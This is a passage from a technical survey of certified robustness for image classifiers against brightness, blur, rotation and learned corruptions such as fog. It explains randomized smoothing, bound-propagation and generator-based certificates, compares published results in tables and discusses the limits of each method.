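The proof for brightness works because two shifts in a row amount to a single shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if it has this property in general. Write φ(x, α) for the image x transformed with parameter α. The transformation is resolvable if, for any α and β, there is a γ that does not depend on the image, such that

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ).

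For a fixed α, the function from β to γ must also be smooth and give a different γ for each β. If γ = α + β, the transformation is *additive*.

When an attacker applies α and the smoothed classifier then applies a random β, the base classifier sees the original image transformed with a single parameter γ. The attack therefore only changes the distribution of the parameter. The same worst-case argument as for pixel noise then shows how many votes the winning class can lose from this change. This argument works for any smoothing distribution, so researchers can choose one that suits the transformation.

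Moving an image by whole pixels is additive if reflections of the image fill the gap at the edge. It is not additive with black filling, because content pushed over the edge is lost. But there are finitely many whole-pixel moves, so one can test each of them.

Combined contrast and brightness changes are resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues write them as eᵏ(x + b), where b shifts the brightness and eᵏ scales the contrast. If an attacker first scales the contrast by eᵏ, a later random shift β is equivalent to a shift of e⁻ᵏβ on the original image. The distribution of random shifts therefore has a different width for the attacked image than for the original, so the simple formula does not apply. Li and colleagues first bound how many votes the winning class can lose when the width changes, then apply a Gaussian formula to the reduced share. When contrast falls by 40%, for example,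 the first step reduces a 99% vote share to a guaranteed 88%.

### Blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. Li and colleagues measure the blur's strength by the variance α of that curve, so α = 36 means a standard deviation of 6 pixels. Blurring with α and then β is the same as blurring once with α + β, because variances add.

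Blur strength cannot be negative, so a two-sided bell curve is a poor choice for randomising it. An exponential distribution works better. It gives strength t the probability density λe^(−λt) for t ≥ 0, and its average is 1/λ. The derivation takes three steps:

1. If the image already has blur α, the total blur is α plus the random amount. Its density is zero below α and λe^(−λ(t−α)) above it, which is e^(λα) times the original density.
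2. No set of blur strengths can therefore become more than e^(λα) times as likely as before. On the original image, the base classifier gives a wrong label on a share of at most 1 − p of the draws, where "wrong" means different from the winning class. After the attack, that share is at most (1 − p)e^(λα).
3. The winning class keeps its majority if this is below one half. Solving (1 − p)e^(λα) < ½ for α gives

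α < −ln(2(1 − p))/λ.

With an average blur of 10 (λ = 0.1) and p = 0.99, the certificate covers every blur up to α = 39, a standard deviation of about 6.3 pixels. At p = 0.9, it covers every blur up to α = 16, a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Li and colleagues compared exponential, uniform and one-sided Gaussian distributions with equal variance on three datasets. The exponential distribution gave the largest average certified range on all three.

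The amount of randomness has to match the range being certified. To certify blur up to 36 on ImageNet with an average random blur of 5, the winning class would need 99.96% of the votes, and no test image reached that share. With an average of 10, it needs 98.6%, and 51.6% of images did. With an average of 20, certified accuracy was 48.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 59.2% to 53.2%.

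The certificate covers only further blurring of the given image. If that image is already a blurred version of a sharp one, the same argument can guarantee the same answer for the sharp image only if the blur was below ln(2p)/λ. With λ = 0.1, this limit is at most 6.9 for any p.

### Why rotation does not compose

Rotating a picture moves most pixels to positions between grid points. Software fills in the grid by *interpolation*, usually as a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. This softens the picture slightly, and a second rotation softens it again, so two rotations by 15 degrees give a different image from one rotation by 30 degrees.

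For example, suppose a row of pixels has a sharp edge, with values 0, 0, 1, 1. Moving the row by a whole pixel leaves the edge sharp, but moving it by half a pixel twice, averaging neighboring values each time, produces intermediate values of 0.25 and 0.75. Scaling an image causes the same problem.

If an attacker rotates an image and the classifier then applies random rotations, the base classifier receives images that have been interpolated twice, whereas the votes on the original image come from images interpolated once. To compare the votes in the two cases, the proof needs a bound on how much interpolation changes the base classifier's answers.

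### Bounding the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues solve this with two layers of smoothing. They first find a bound E on the ℓ2 distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle. The inner layer adds pixel noise and certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least E, so its answer is the same for both versions. The outer layer, which votes over random angles, can therefore treat rotations as if they composed. To account for the probability ρ that the bound or the inner certificate fails, they lower the winning class's share of the vote from p to p − ρ before applying the usual formula for the range of angles.

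They offer three versions of the method, which differ in how they treat E:

- BaseSPT ignores the interpolation error, so it has no guarantee.
- DistSPT estimates E from training images. Its guarantee holds for a random image from the same source, with a small chance of failure.
- IndivSPT computes a bound for the particular image it receives.

IndivSPT addresses the problem that a deployed classifier receives only the rotated picture, not the original. This makes no difference for an ℓ2 ball, because a large enough ball around the altered image also contains the original. But rotating a picture back does not restore the original, because interpolation has already changed the pixels. IndivSPT therefore works backwards from the received picture to find a lower and an upper limit for every pixel of the possible originals, and bounds the interpolation error for all of them at once.

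This calculation is slow and loses precision. Fischer and colleagues report results only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For attacks that rotate a digit by up to 10 degrees, the classifier labeled 98% of the rotated digits correctly. For 76% of those, they could certify that the original digit would get the same label, which took about 46 seconds per image.

DistSPT also works on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an attacker limited to 30 degrees, it correctly classified and certified 73% of images. Some of these certificates covered only part of the attacker's range, and a quarter were no wider than about 12 degrees. On full ImageNet, it correctly classified and certified 23% of images, with a median certified range of 16 degrees. The full ImageNet certificate also covers only random rotations. Computing the worst interpolation error for large images took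 too long, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random angles.

On ImageNet images rotated by up to 30 degrees to mislead the network, BaseSPT raised accuracy from 56% to 76% by voting over random angles, matching the accuracy on unrotated images. However, the attack chose its angles to fool the ordinary network, so an attack aimed at the vote might be more effective.

### Sampling angles and filling the gaps

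For rotation, Li and colleagues use an ordinary smoothed classifier with pixel noise and no random angles, and check its certificates at many angles across the range. If the ℓ2 balls around the sampled rotations are large enough to contain all rotations in between, the classifier's answer is constant over the whole range.

This works for any transformation that is *differentially resolvable*, meaning that a second, resolvable transformation can turn one transformed version of an image into any other. For rotation, the second transformation adds the pixel difference between the two rotated images. Li and colleagues note that the definition covers any transformation whose pixel values change continuously with its parameters, apart from a finite number of jumps.

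The procedure for a range of angles is as follows:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles and rotate the image to each.
2. Find a number M such that every rotation in the range lies within ℓ2 distance M of one of these N images.
3. At each of the N angles, use pixel-noise smoothing to check that the label matches and that the certified radius exceeds M. If one angle fails, there is no certificate.

The second step is the difficult one, because M has to hold for infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues place n further angles in each gap and measure how far the images rotated by those angles are from the images at the two ends of the gap. They then add a margin based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared distance can grow between neighbouring angles. They compute this constant from each pixel's distance from the centre and how much the brightness varies along its path.

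Using two levels of angles (stratified sampling) saves computation because the finer level only involves comparing images. The network runs only at the N coarse angles, on up to 10,000 noisy copies at each. In one CIFAR-10 setting, N was 556 and n was 200, and computing M took under two seconds. The program stops drawing copies at an angle as soon as the radius is certainly above M. An ImageNet certificate still takes roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

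The sampled angles have to be very close together because the certified radius around each one is small. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes at every angle, the radius is 1.16, which on an ImageNet input is a root-mean-square change of less than one brightness level. The certificate covers a change as large as a 30-degree rotation by joining hundreds of these small balls.

### Results and their price

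The table gives results on ImageNet for several transformations and their combinations. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search for the most damaging parameters. The ordinary network was 74.4% accurate on unaltered images.

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
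| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | α up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness | α up to 10, 10 pixels, ±20% each | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
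| Scaling and brightness | ±30% each | 23.4% | 36.0% | 8.8% |

The certificate for rotation was the first on full ImageNet to cover every angle within 30 degrees rather than random ones. The classifier has to recognise rotated pictures under heavy pixel noise, which lowers its accuracy to only 46.2% on unaltered images. Under the attacks Li and colleagues tried, it did no better than the ordinary network on rotation and worse on scaling. They explain that a single rotation or scaling does little damage even to an undefended network. A user concerned only with these two changes would lose over 20 points of ordinary accuracy and gain a proof, but no measured improvement under attack.

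The smoothed classifiers have a clear advantage once an attacker can combine changes. To cover rotation and brightness together, Li and colleagues randomise the brightness along with the pixels. If M is the largest gap between rotations and b the largest brightness shift, the certified pixel radius R at every sampled angle must satisfy

R > √(M² + (σb/σ_b)²),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the random brightness. A further ℓ2 change of length r replaces M by M + r. On CIFAR-10, rotations within 30 degrees, brightness shifts within 20% and a pixel change of length 0.05 together reduced the ordinary network to 0.4%. The smoothed classifier kept 64.0%, and its certified accuracy was 55.2%.

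In theory, the method could cover rotation, scaling, blur, brightness, contrast and translation all at once, but every parameter that has to be sampled on a grid multiplies the number of grid points. Combining a hundred angles with a hundred scales would require 10,000 certificates for one image. Li and colleagues also argue that combining more than two transformations tends to produce images that even people struggle to recognise.

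The 30.4% figure probably understates what is now possible. The procedure works with any pixel-noise classifier, and Fischer and colleagues likewise expected gains in ℓp certification to carry over directly to their method. Diffusion denoisers have since improved ℓp certification. But a better classifier would not reduce the computation needed for sampling, and running a denoiser at every angle would make it slower.

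### Proofs without random votes

Bound propagation can also certify geometric changes, with no chance of failure from unlucky sampling. An ℓ∞ ball is easy to describe because each pixel varies between two fixed limits. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, geometric transformations do not give such a simple region. Letting each pixel vary independently over all the values it takes during a rotation would include many images that no rotation produces.

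DeepG, a method that Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, gives every pixel a lower and an upper limit that are straight-line functions of the angle. This preserves some of the connection between pixels that change together. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds a lower limit:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles and fit the highest straight line, on average, that stays below all of them. The line may still cross the true curve between samples.
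2. Bound how fast the gap between curve and line can change as the angle changes. This is another Lipschitz constant.
3. Split the range into short intervals. In each, the gap is at least its value at the midpoint minus the Lipschitz constant times half the interval's width. Lower the line by enough to make the smallest possible gap zero.

Suppose the gap at the midpoint of a half-degree interval is 0.05 and changes by at most 0.1 per degree. Then the gap is at least 0.025 throughout the interval. The upper limit is found the same way. Bound propagation then carries both limits through the network.

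Li and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, allowing the earlier ones up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Change | TSS | DeepG | Interval bounds | DistSPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within 10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 20.2% | 37% |
| Rotation within 30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 22% |
| Scaling within 30% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

DeepG comes fairly close for small rotations but does much worse over wide ranges, and it could not handle ImageNet. Splitting the range into smaller pieces makes the limits tighter but takes more computation. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses several line segments per limit instead of one, so the limits follow the curve more closely. According to Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, the solver this requires scales poorly to large networks.

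Super-DeepG keeps DeepG's straight lines but replaces its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. It is up to 526 times faster with equivalent precision. It also certifies networks on Tiny ImageNet that had no special training for geometric changes. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing. They rule out randomized smoothing because its guarantees are not deterministic. For such a system, a smaller network with an exact proof may be preferable to a larger one whose certificates can fail once in a thousand runs.

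### Bounding how fast the vote changes

A later smoothing method avoids a separate derivation for each combination of transformations. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, bound how fast the vote can change as the parameters move away from their starting values. Let h be the winning class's vote share on the original image. The other classes start with at most 1 − h and need one half to overturn the answer. A function ξ rescales vote shares so that they change at a limited rate, and ĝ(β) adds up that limit along a path from no change to the parameters β. The answer stays the same if

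ĝ(β) < ξ(½) − ξ(1 − h).

For brightness with Gaussian smoothing, ξ is σΦ⁻¹ and ĝ is the size of the shift, which again gives σΦ⁻¹(h). For more complicated transformations, both functions are estimated numerically, once per transformation. This extends certificates to combinations such as a contrast change and gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power.

| Change on ImageNet | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
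|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Translation | 56 pixels in each direction | 49% | 28% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40%, ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Brightness and translation | ±0.2, 56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Contrast and translation | ±20%, 25 pixels | 9% | not reported |

The large advantage on translation is doubtful. Li and colleagues had certified 50.0% of images against moves of up to 100 pixels, farther than the 79 pixels between opposite extremes of one quadrant in Korzh and colleagues' test. The older method's 28% may therefore reflect the settings in which Korzh and colleagues ran it. Korzh and colleagues certified 20% of images against a combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast, while Li and colleagues had certified 32.8% with wider ranges of translation, brightness and contrast. Korzh and colleagues used only 1,000 votes per image, which limits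 how much they can certify.

The new framework is more flexible but not clearly stronger. It applies only to resolvable transformations, so it does not cover rotation. Its certificates depend on numerical estimates of ξ and ĝ. Korzh and colleagues found that the errors in these estimates are insignificant with enough samples.

### Corruptions outside the certified family

Li and colleagues also tested whether training for certificates helps with other corruptions. They took classifiers trained for the combination of blur, brightness, contrast and translation, and ran them on the highest severity level of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

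| Classifier | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| AugMix | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| TSS | 67.4% | 21.9% |

The TSS classifier narrowly beat AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, but on ImageNet-C it gained only about half as much as AugMix. Both test sets include brightness, contrast and several kinds of blur, although Li and colleagues describe the corruptions as unforeseen. Part of the TSS classifier's gain may therefore come from corruptions that resemble its training transformations, the same problem Mintun and colleagues found with AugMix. The averages do not show how the classifier did on snow or frost. All these figures are measured accuracy, because the certificates do not cover the corruptions in the test sets.

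### One named family at a time

Each certificate covers a single family of changes defined by a formula. A classifier with a certificate for rotations within 30 degrees may still fail on a slightly blurred picture, or on one rotated by 5 degrees and then darkened. Covering rotation and darkening together requires a new certificate, which usually has a smaller range or lower certified accuracy.

Even a small departure from the formula can exceed what a certificate covers. Li and colleagues added the ℓ2 allowance of 0.05 to represent an attacker who does not perform the transformation exactly. Saving a rotated ImageNet picture as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value, and the rounding errors together have an ℓ2 norm of about 0.4. The allowance is therefore too small to cover even this step, although the certificates for some images will tolerate more than 0.05. Fischer and colleagues include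 rounding in their error bound. Neither group models the tilting of a real camera, which also changes the perspective and brings new objects into view.

Some weather effects have a simple formula. Blending a picture x with a fixed layer of haze F at strength t gives (1 − t)x + tF. Blending in the same layer again at strength s reduces the weight of the original picture to (1 − s)(1 − t). The quantity −ln(1 − t) is therefore additive, so the proof for blur also applies here. But this certificate would hold only for the layer F. Real fog varies in pattern and with distance, and no short formula describes all of it.

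In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) describe certificates for specific transformations as interpretable but limited to families chosen in advance. Their method instead estimates the directions of natural variation from neighbouring images. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to specify changes in colour, style, texture or background. Neither method needs a formula for each change, but their guarantees depend on how well the data or the prompts represent that change.

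## Certificates for changes learned from data

The proofs for rotation and brightness start from a formula for the change. Snow, defocus blur and pixelation have no formula that suits such a proof. A benchmark can apply pixelation with a short program, but pixelating a picture twice is not the same as a single, stronger pixelation, so the argument for transformations that compose does not work. Real snowfall has no such program. But researchers often have pairs of pictures that show the same scene with and without the change. Several groups have trained a neural network on such pairs to imitate the change, and then proved robustness to every image that the network can produce within a stated limit.

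### A ball of latent codes

Like Robey and colleagues, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, use a generator g that alters a clean picture x according to a list of numbers z, the *latent code*. One code might produce fog and another blur. The learned *perturbation set* of x is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}.

The limit r applies to the code and not to the pixels, so a small ball of codes can contain very large pixel changes.

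The generator is one part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks that learn together from pairs of clean and altered pictures:

1. The encoder sees both pictures and returns a bell curve over the codes that could describe the change between them.
2. The prior network sees only the clean picture and returns a bell curve over the codes that are plausible for it.
3. The decoder, which is the generator g, takes the clean picture and a code drawn from the encoder's bell curve, and tries to reproduce the altered picture.

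Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the difference between the two bell curves. After training, Wong and Kolter measure codes on a scale where zero is the centre of the prior network's curve and one unit is its standard deviation.

A learned set is meant to have two properties. The *necessary subset* property requires that, for a real image and its altered version, the set contains an image close to the altered one. Proofs and worst-case attacks depend on this, since a proof does not cover real fog if the set leaves it out. The *sufficient likelihood* property requires that codes drawn at random give the real altered image a high enough probability on average. This matters when random images from the set serve as extra training data.

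Wong and Kolter prove that good training results imply both properties. For the necessary subset property, let e be the average squared reconstruction error for a pair, and let s be the radius that holds a share q of a standard bell curve in the latent space. Some code within s of the centre of the encoder's curve must have an error of at most e/q, because otherwise the codes inside that radius would by themselves push the average above e. The distance of this code from the centre of the prior network's curve is at most

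Bs + √(K₁ + … + K_k),

where K_i limits how much the two curves differ in dimension i, and B is a constant that approaches 1 as they come to agree.

For the full set, they choose the smallest ball that contains the encoder's best code for every pair in a validation set. They regard too large a set as safer than too small a one.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 corruptions

Wong and Kolter trained a generator on 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, leaving out the three noise corruptions. The full set has a latent radius of 28. Smoothing works as it does for pixels, except that the classifier adds the noise to the latent code and returns the most common prediction over the generated images. The usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p), then gives a certified radius in the latent space.

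The table gives certified accuracy at latent radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the altered pictures.

| Noise σ | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

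They chose each σ so that 10,000 unanimous votes would reach exactly one of the three radii, which explains the zeros in the first two rows. The 86.7% at radius 2.7 may be a misprint. It equals the accuracy on clean images, which would mean that every correctly classified image has a radius of at least 2.7, yet fewer than half of them reach 3.9.

The radius also determines which corruptions a certificate covers, because each corruption has its own range of distances in the latent space. A ball of radius 5 contains defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but not fog, frost, snow, elastic stretching or frosted glass. The certificates at radius 3.9 therefore cover most defocus blur and JPEG compression but almost no snow.

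No image had a certificate at a radius of 10.2. Wong and Kolter suspect that the noise needed for this radius is too strong. They give the typical length of the noise vectors as 23, close to the edge of the full set. But their latent space has about 500 dimensions, so the length at σ = 3.19 would be about 71, far outside the range of codes the decoder learned from. Networks can do better at this radius if no proof is required. One that Wong and Kolter trained on the most damaging codes kept 55.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 16.8% for AugMix and 10.1% for standard training.

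They also learned real changes in lighting from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with a material such as fabric or plastic. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting and certified 12.4% at a radius that contains half of the lighting changes. An ordinary network trained on the same photographs labelled 45.2% correctly.

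### Classifying the picture that arrives

The proof for latent codes compares two votes over pictures that the generator made from the same clean picture x. But a camera in fog captures only the foggy picture, and, as with rotation, changing that picture a second time is not the same as changing x once with another code. The certificate therefore doesn't apply to a classifier that never sees x.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, address this problem. They train a surrogate network τ to imitate a corruption with parameter θ, such as the strength of a blur:

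τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

Here F₂ turns the picture into an internal encoding, F₁ turns the parameter into a shift of that encoding, and H turns the sum into the altered picture. In practice F₁ is linear, with F₁(θ) = A₁θ + b₁.

The smoothed classifier passes its input picture through the surrogate many times, each time drawing a random θ with standard deviation σ₁ and adding random noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the encoding. If an attacker makes the corruption slightly stronger, the encoding of the input moves. If the corruption composed perfectly, an increase in θ would move the encoding in the same way, and the usual argument would apply. For zoom blur or pixelation, part of the movement is in directions that no value of θ can produce. The added noise has a component in every direction of the encoding, so it can absorb this part of the movement.

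The main theorem bounds the cost of doing so. If the winning class has an average score of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the answer stays the same for every corruption parameter ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ R, where

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M)

and

M = the maximum over ξ of √(1/σ₁² + ‖∂F₂(y_ξ)/∂ξ − A₁‖²/σ₂²).

Here y_ξ is the image after corruption with parameter ξ. The derivative is the rate at which the image's encoding moves as ξ grows, and A₁ is the rate at which θ can move the encoding. M is therefore the fastest rate at which an attacker can shift the combined noise, measured in standard deviations. If the two rates are equal, M is 1/σ₁ and the formula reduces to the one for brightness.

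With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and a difference of 0.3 between the rates, M is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. A class with a score of 99% then has a radius of 0.65, compared with 1.16 for a corruption that composes perfectly. A larger σ₂ reduces this loss of radius but also degrades the image. For rotational blur on CIFAR-10 with σ₁ = 0.5, certified accuracy fell from 48.4% to 18.3% when σ₂ rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

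### What GSmooth certifies

The table shows GSmooth's results for four corruptions that no earlier method in the comparison could certify. The last two columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that search for the most damaging parameter.

| Corruption | Limit on the parameter | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-100, certified | GSmooth, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
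| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% | 25.5% | 16.6% |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

Certified accuracy is high on handwritten digits and low on photographs. Under attack, GSmooth is 9 to 12 points more accurate than the ordinary network. For changes that already had certificates, GSmooth does about as well as TSS, the earlier method that needs a formula. On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 67.4% of images against Gaussian blur, compared with 63.6% for TSS, and 65.6% against rotations within 10 degrees, compared with 70.6% for TSS.

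Hao and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy on six corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. GSmooth beat AugMix on five of them, by 1.9 points (motion blur) to 25.8 points (pixelation), but was 10.3 points worse on brightness. It never led TSS by more than 1.9 points, so the learned surrogate seems to add little to average accuracy. All six corruptions are deterministic. Hao and colleagues use snow as their opening illustration but give no certificate for it.

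### Exact proofs over a learned set

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, prove robustness over learned sets without using votes over random samples. They connect a generator like Wong and Kolter's to the classifier to form one network that takes the latent code as input. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs or counterexamples, then checks whether any code in the ball changes the label.

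Most generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that verifiers can only approximate. Wu and colleagues first enclose the curve between straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that exists only because the enclosure is too loose, they tighten the enclosure around that point and try again. They don't approximate the whole curve finely because that would make the search too slow.

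They trained a separate generator for each corruption and tested 100 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly. They certified all 100 images against Gaussian blur at latent radius 0.1 and 94 at 0.5. They certified 84 against fog at radius 0.1 but only 11 at 0.5, where each image took more than four minutes on average. These radii are not comparable with Wong and Kolter's, because each generator has its own latent space. Problems of this kind have since become a standard test for verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes one with sheared handwritten digits.

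### Latent codes and concepts

Some generators create a whole picture from a latent code, without starting from a clean picture. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such generators to compare ordinary classifiers with *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict attributes that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict the class. The generators also have an internal layer of concepts, each of which can be switched on or off before the picture is generated.

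Gaussian noise on the latent code gives the usual ℓ2 radius. Zhang and colleagues flip each concept with probability ρ and certify how many concepts an attacker can flip without changing the prediction. The proof ranks the possible random flips by how much more likely the attack makes them, as the proof for pixel noise does with points in image space. With ρ = 0.2, for example, a class needs more than 87.5% of the votes to guarantee that it keeps its majority after any single flip by the attacker.

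On CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, latent noise with σ = 0.10 gave an average radius of 0.103 for the ordinary classifier and 0.092 for the concept model. Neither had useful protection against concept flips, as both averaged less than 0.01 certified flips. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, both came close to the largest latent radius that 1,000 votes can certify. With ρ = 0.2, both could withstand about three flips among 18 concepts. Class similarity therefore mattered far more than whether the classifier used concepts. In separate attacks on the bird classifiers, the concept model was more robust than the ordinary classifier to changes in the latent code but less robust to changes in the concepts.

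These tests use only generated pictures on which the two classifiers agreed, with the shared answer taken as the correct label. They measure the stability of answers, not their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues caution that results may differ for real pictures outside the generator's range. Certifying a photograph of a real bird would first require a latent code that reproduces the photograph.

Niazi and colleagues use no generator. They find the 500 pictures in a dataset closest to x and shape the noise to match the variation among them. The certificate covers an ellipsoid that is long in directions where these pictures differ a lot and short where they hardly differ. When the task was to classify whether a face was smiling, this method certified 92% of pictures at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary pixel noise. However, the method multiplies σ by the local variation, so the same σ means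 a different amount of noise, and the two figures refer to regions of different size and shape.

The usual proof fails if the shape of the noise changes between pictures. Their guarantee therefore uses the shape computed at the original picture x even for altered versions of x, which have different neighbours and could otherwise get a different shape. As with Wong and Kolter's method, someone who receives only the altered picture cannot run the classifier that the proof describes.

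### Whether the learned set contains the real change

The main objection to all of these methods is that the proof covers only the images the learned model can produce, which may not include the real corruption. An ℓ2 ball contains every image within its radius by definition, but the contents of a learned set depend on the training data and the network. If the set misses real corrupted images, the certificate gives false assurance. Including unrealistic images is less serious, because it makes a certificate harder to obtain but does not make it unsafe.

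Wong and Kolter respond with measurements on test images. The closest image in the full set differed from the real corrupted image by an average squared error of 0.005 per value on CIFAR-10, and by 0.006 for lighting. The two images would look much the same to a person, but the classifier might still label them differently. Depending on how they scaled the pixel values, an error of 0.005 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of roughly 1 to 4, which is more than pixel smoothing with σ = 0.25 can usually certify. An inner layer of pixel smoothing, like the one Fischer and colleagues used for rotation, would therefore have difficulty covering this error.

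The claim that a ball of radius 3.9 contains half of the corruptions rests on measurement alone, because the theorem about autoencoders does not prove it either. The theorem's bound depends on the training loss for the pair of images in question, which can't be computed without both images. The bound is also too weak at the radii that Wong and Kolter certify. In a latent space of 500 dimensions, half of a standard normal distribution lies more than 22 units from the centre, so with q = ½ the smallest radius within which the theorem guarantees a good code is at least 22. A smaller q reduces this radius, but at 3.9 the error bound e/q is astronomically large.

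The theorem also does not limit how strange the images in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. The function's average can approach zero while its peak grows without limit. At the full radius for lighting, an attack found generated images in which dark shadows began to hide the objects.

Wong and Kolter also tested the smoothed classifier on Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation, which they had held out from the generator's training. With σ = 1.22, the classifier was 83.9% accurate on these, compared with 92.6% on the corruptions the generator had learned. With σ = 3.19, the figures were 65.0% and 84.7%. The classifier retains some robustness to unfamiliar changes, but good accuracy on spatter does not show that the learned set contains spatter. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023),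 which certifies movement along single directions in a generator's latent space, states that it cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training data.

Hao and colleagues offer the most direct answer, an error term in the certificate itself. If the surrogate's output is always within a small enough ℓ2 distance ε of the real corruption, the radius for the real corruption is greater than

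R(1 − Aε),

where A depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. If Aε is 0.1, for example, the real radius is at least 90% of the computed one. They report that their results include this correction and that it is negligible in practice, but they don't give values for A or ε.

The theorem needs a limit on the surrogate's error that always holds for the picture and every parameter in the range, but training only measures that error on a sample of pictures. M has the same problem, because Hao and colleagues find it by searching for the maximum. If the search misses the worst case, M is too small and the certified radius is too large. For pixelation and defocus blur, which the benchmark's own program defines, analysis could in principle bound both errors, as Li and colleagues did for rotation. There is no such program to analyze for snow in a street, only photographs.

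Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They note that a failed proof produces a counterexample that a person can inspect. If it shows plausible fog, the classifier needs work, and if it looks unrealistic, the generator does. This helps during development, but a successful proof produces no image to inspect, and a poor generator can make success easier. In the extreme case, a generator that returned the clean image for every latent code would give every correctly classified image a certificate of unlimited radius. A latent radius therefore means little without separate evidence of how much real variation the ball contains, and Wong and Kolter's percentiles provide that evidence only for corruptions like those in their dataset.

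## Guarantees about average accuracy under corruption

Every certificate described so far covers the worst change in some set. An attacker looks for that change, but fog and sensor failures aren't chosen to cause errors. If one fog pattern in a million makes a classifier misread a road sign, a worst-case proof must fail for that sign, even though fog will almost never cause the mistake.

A statistical guarantee instead limits how often a random corruption leads to a wrong answer. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argued for measuring robustness this way. A network that recognises objects in the path of a car will almost certainly never be perfectly robust, and its maker still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. A failed proof does not help with that decision, but an estimated failure rate does. Mangal, Nori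 and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a similar case for systems that nobody attacks, where a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. (Ravi Mangal later co-wrote the defence of norm balls, which concerns security-critical systems.)

Tolerating rare failures also makes guarantees easier to obtain. With 99.99% confidence instead of 100%, *PROVEN* (2018) certified larger pixel changes than worst-case analysis could. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to withstand most changes rather than all, using considerably less computation than adversarial training.

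### Estimating the chance of a wrong answer

The *probabilistic robustness* of a classifier f at an image x with correct label y is

PR(x) = P(f(T(x)) = y),

where T is a random corruption from a stated distribution, such as fog with random density and pattern. To estimate it, one makes n corrupted copies of x and takes the share p̂ that f labels correctly. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is off by more than ε:

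P(|p̂ − PR(x)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

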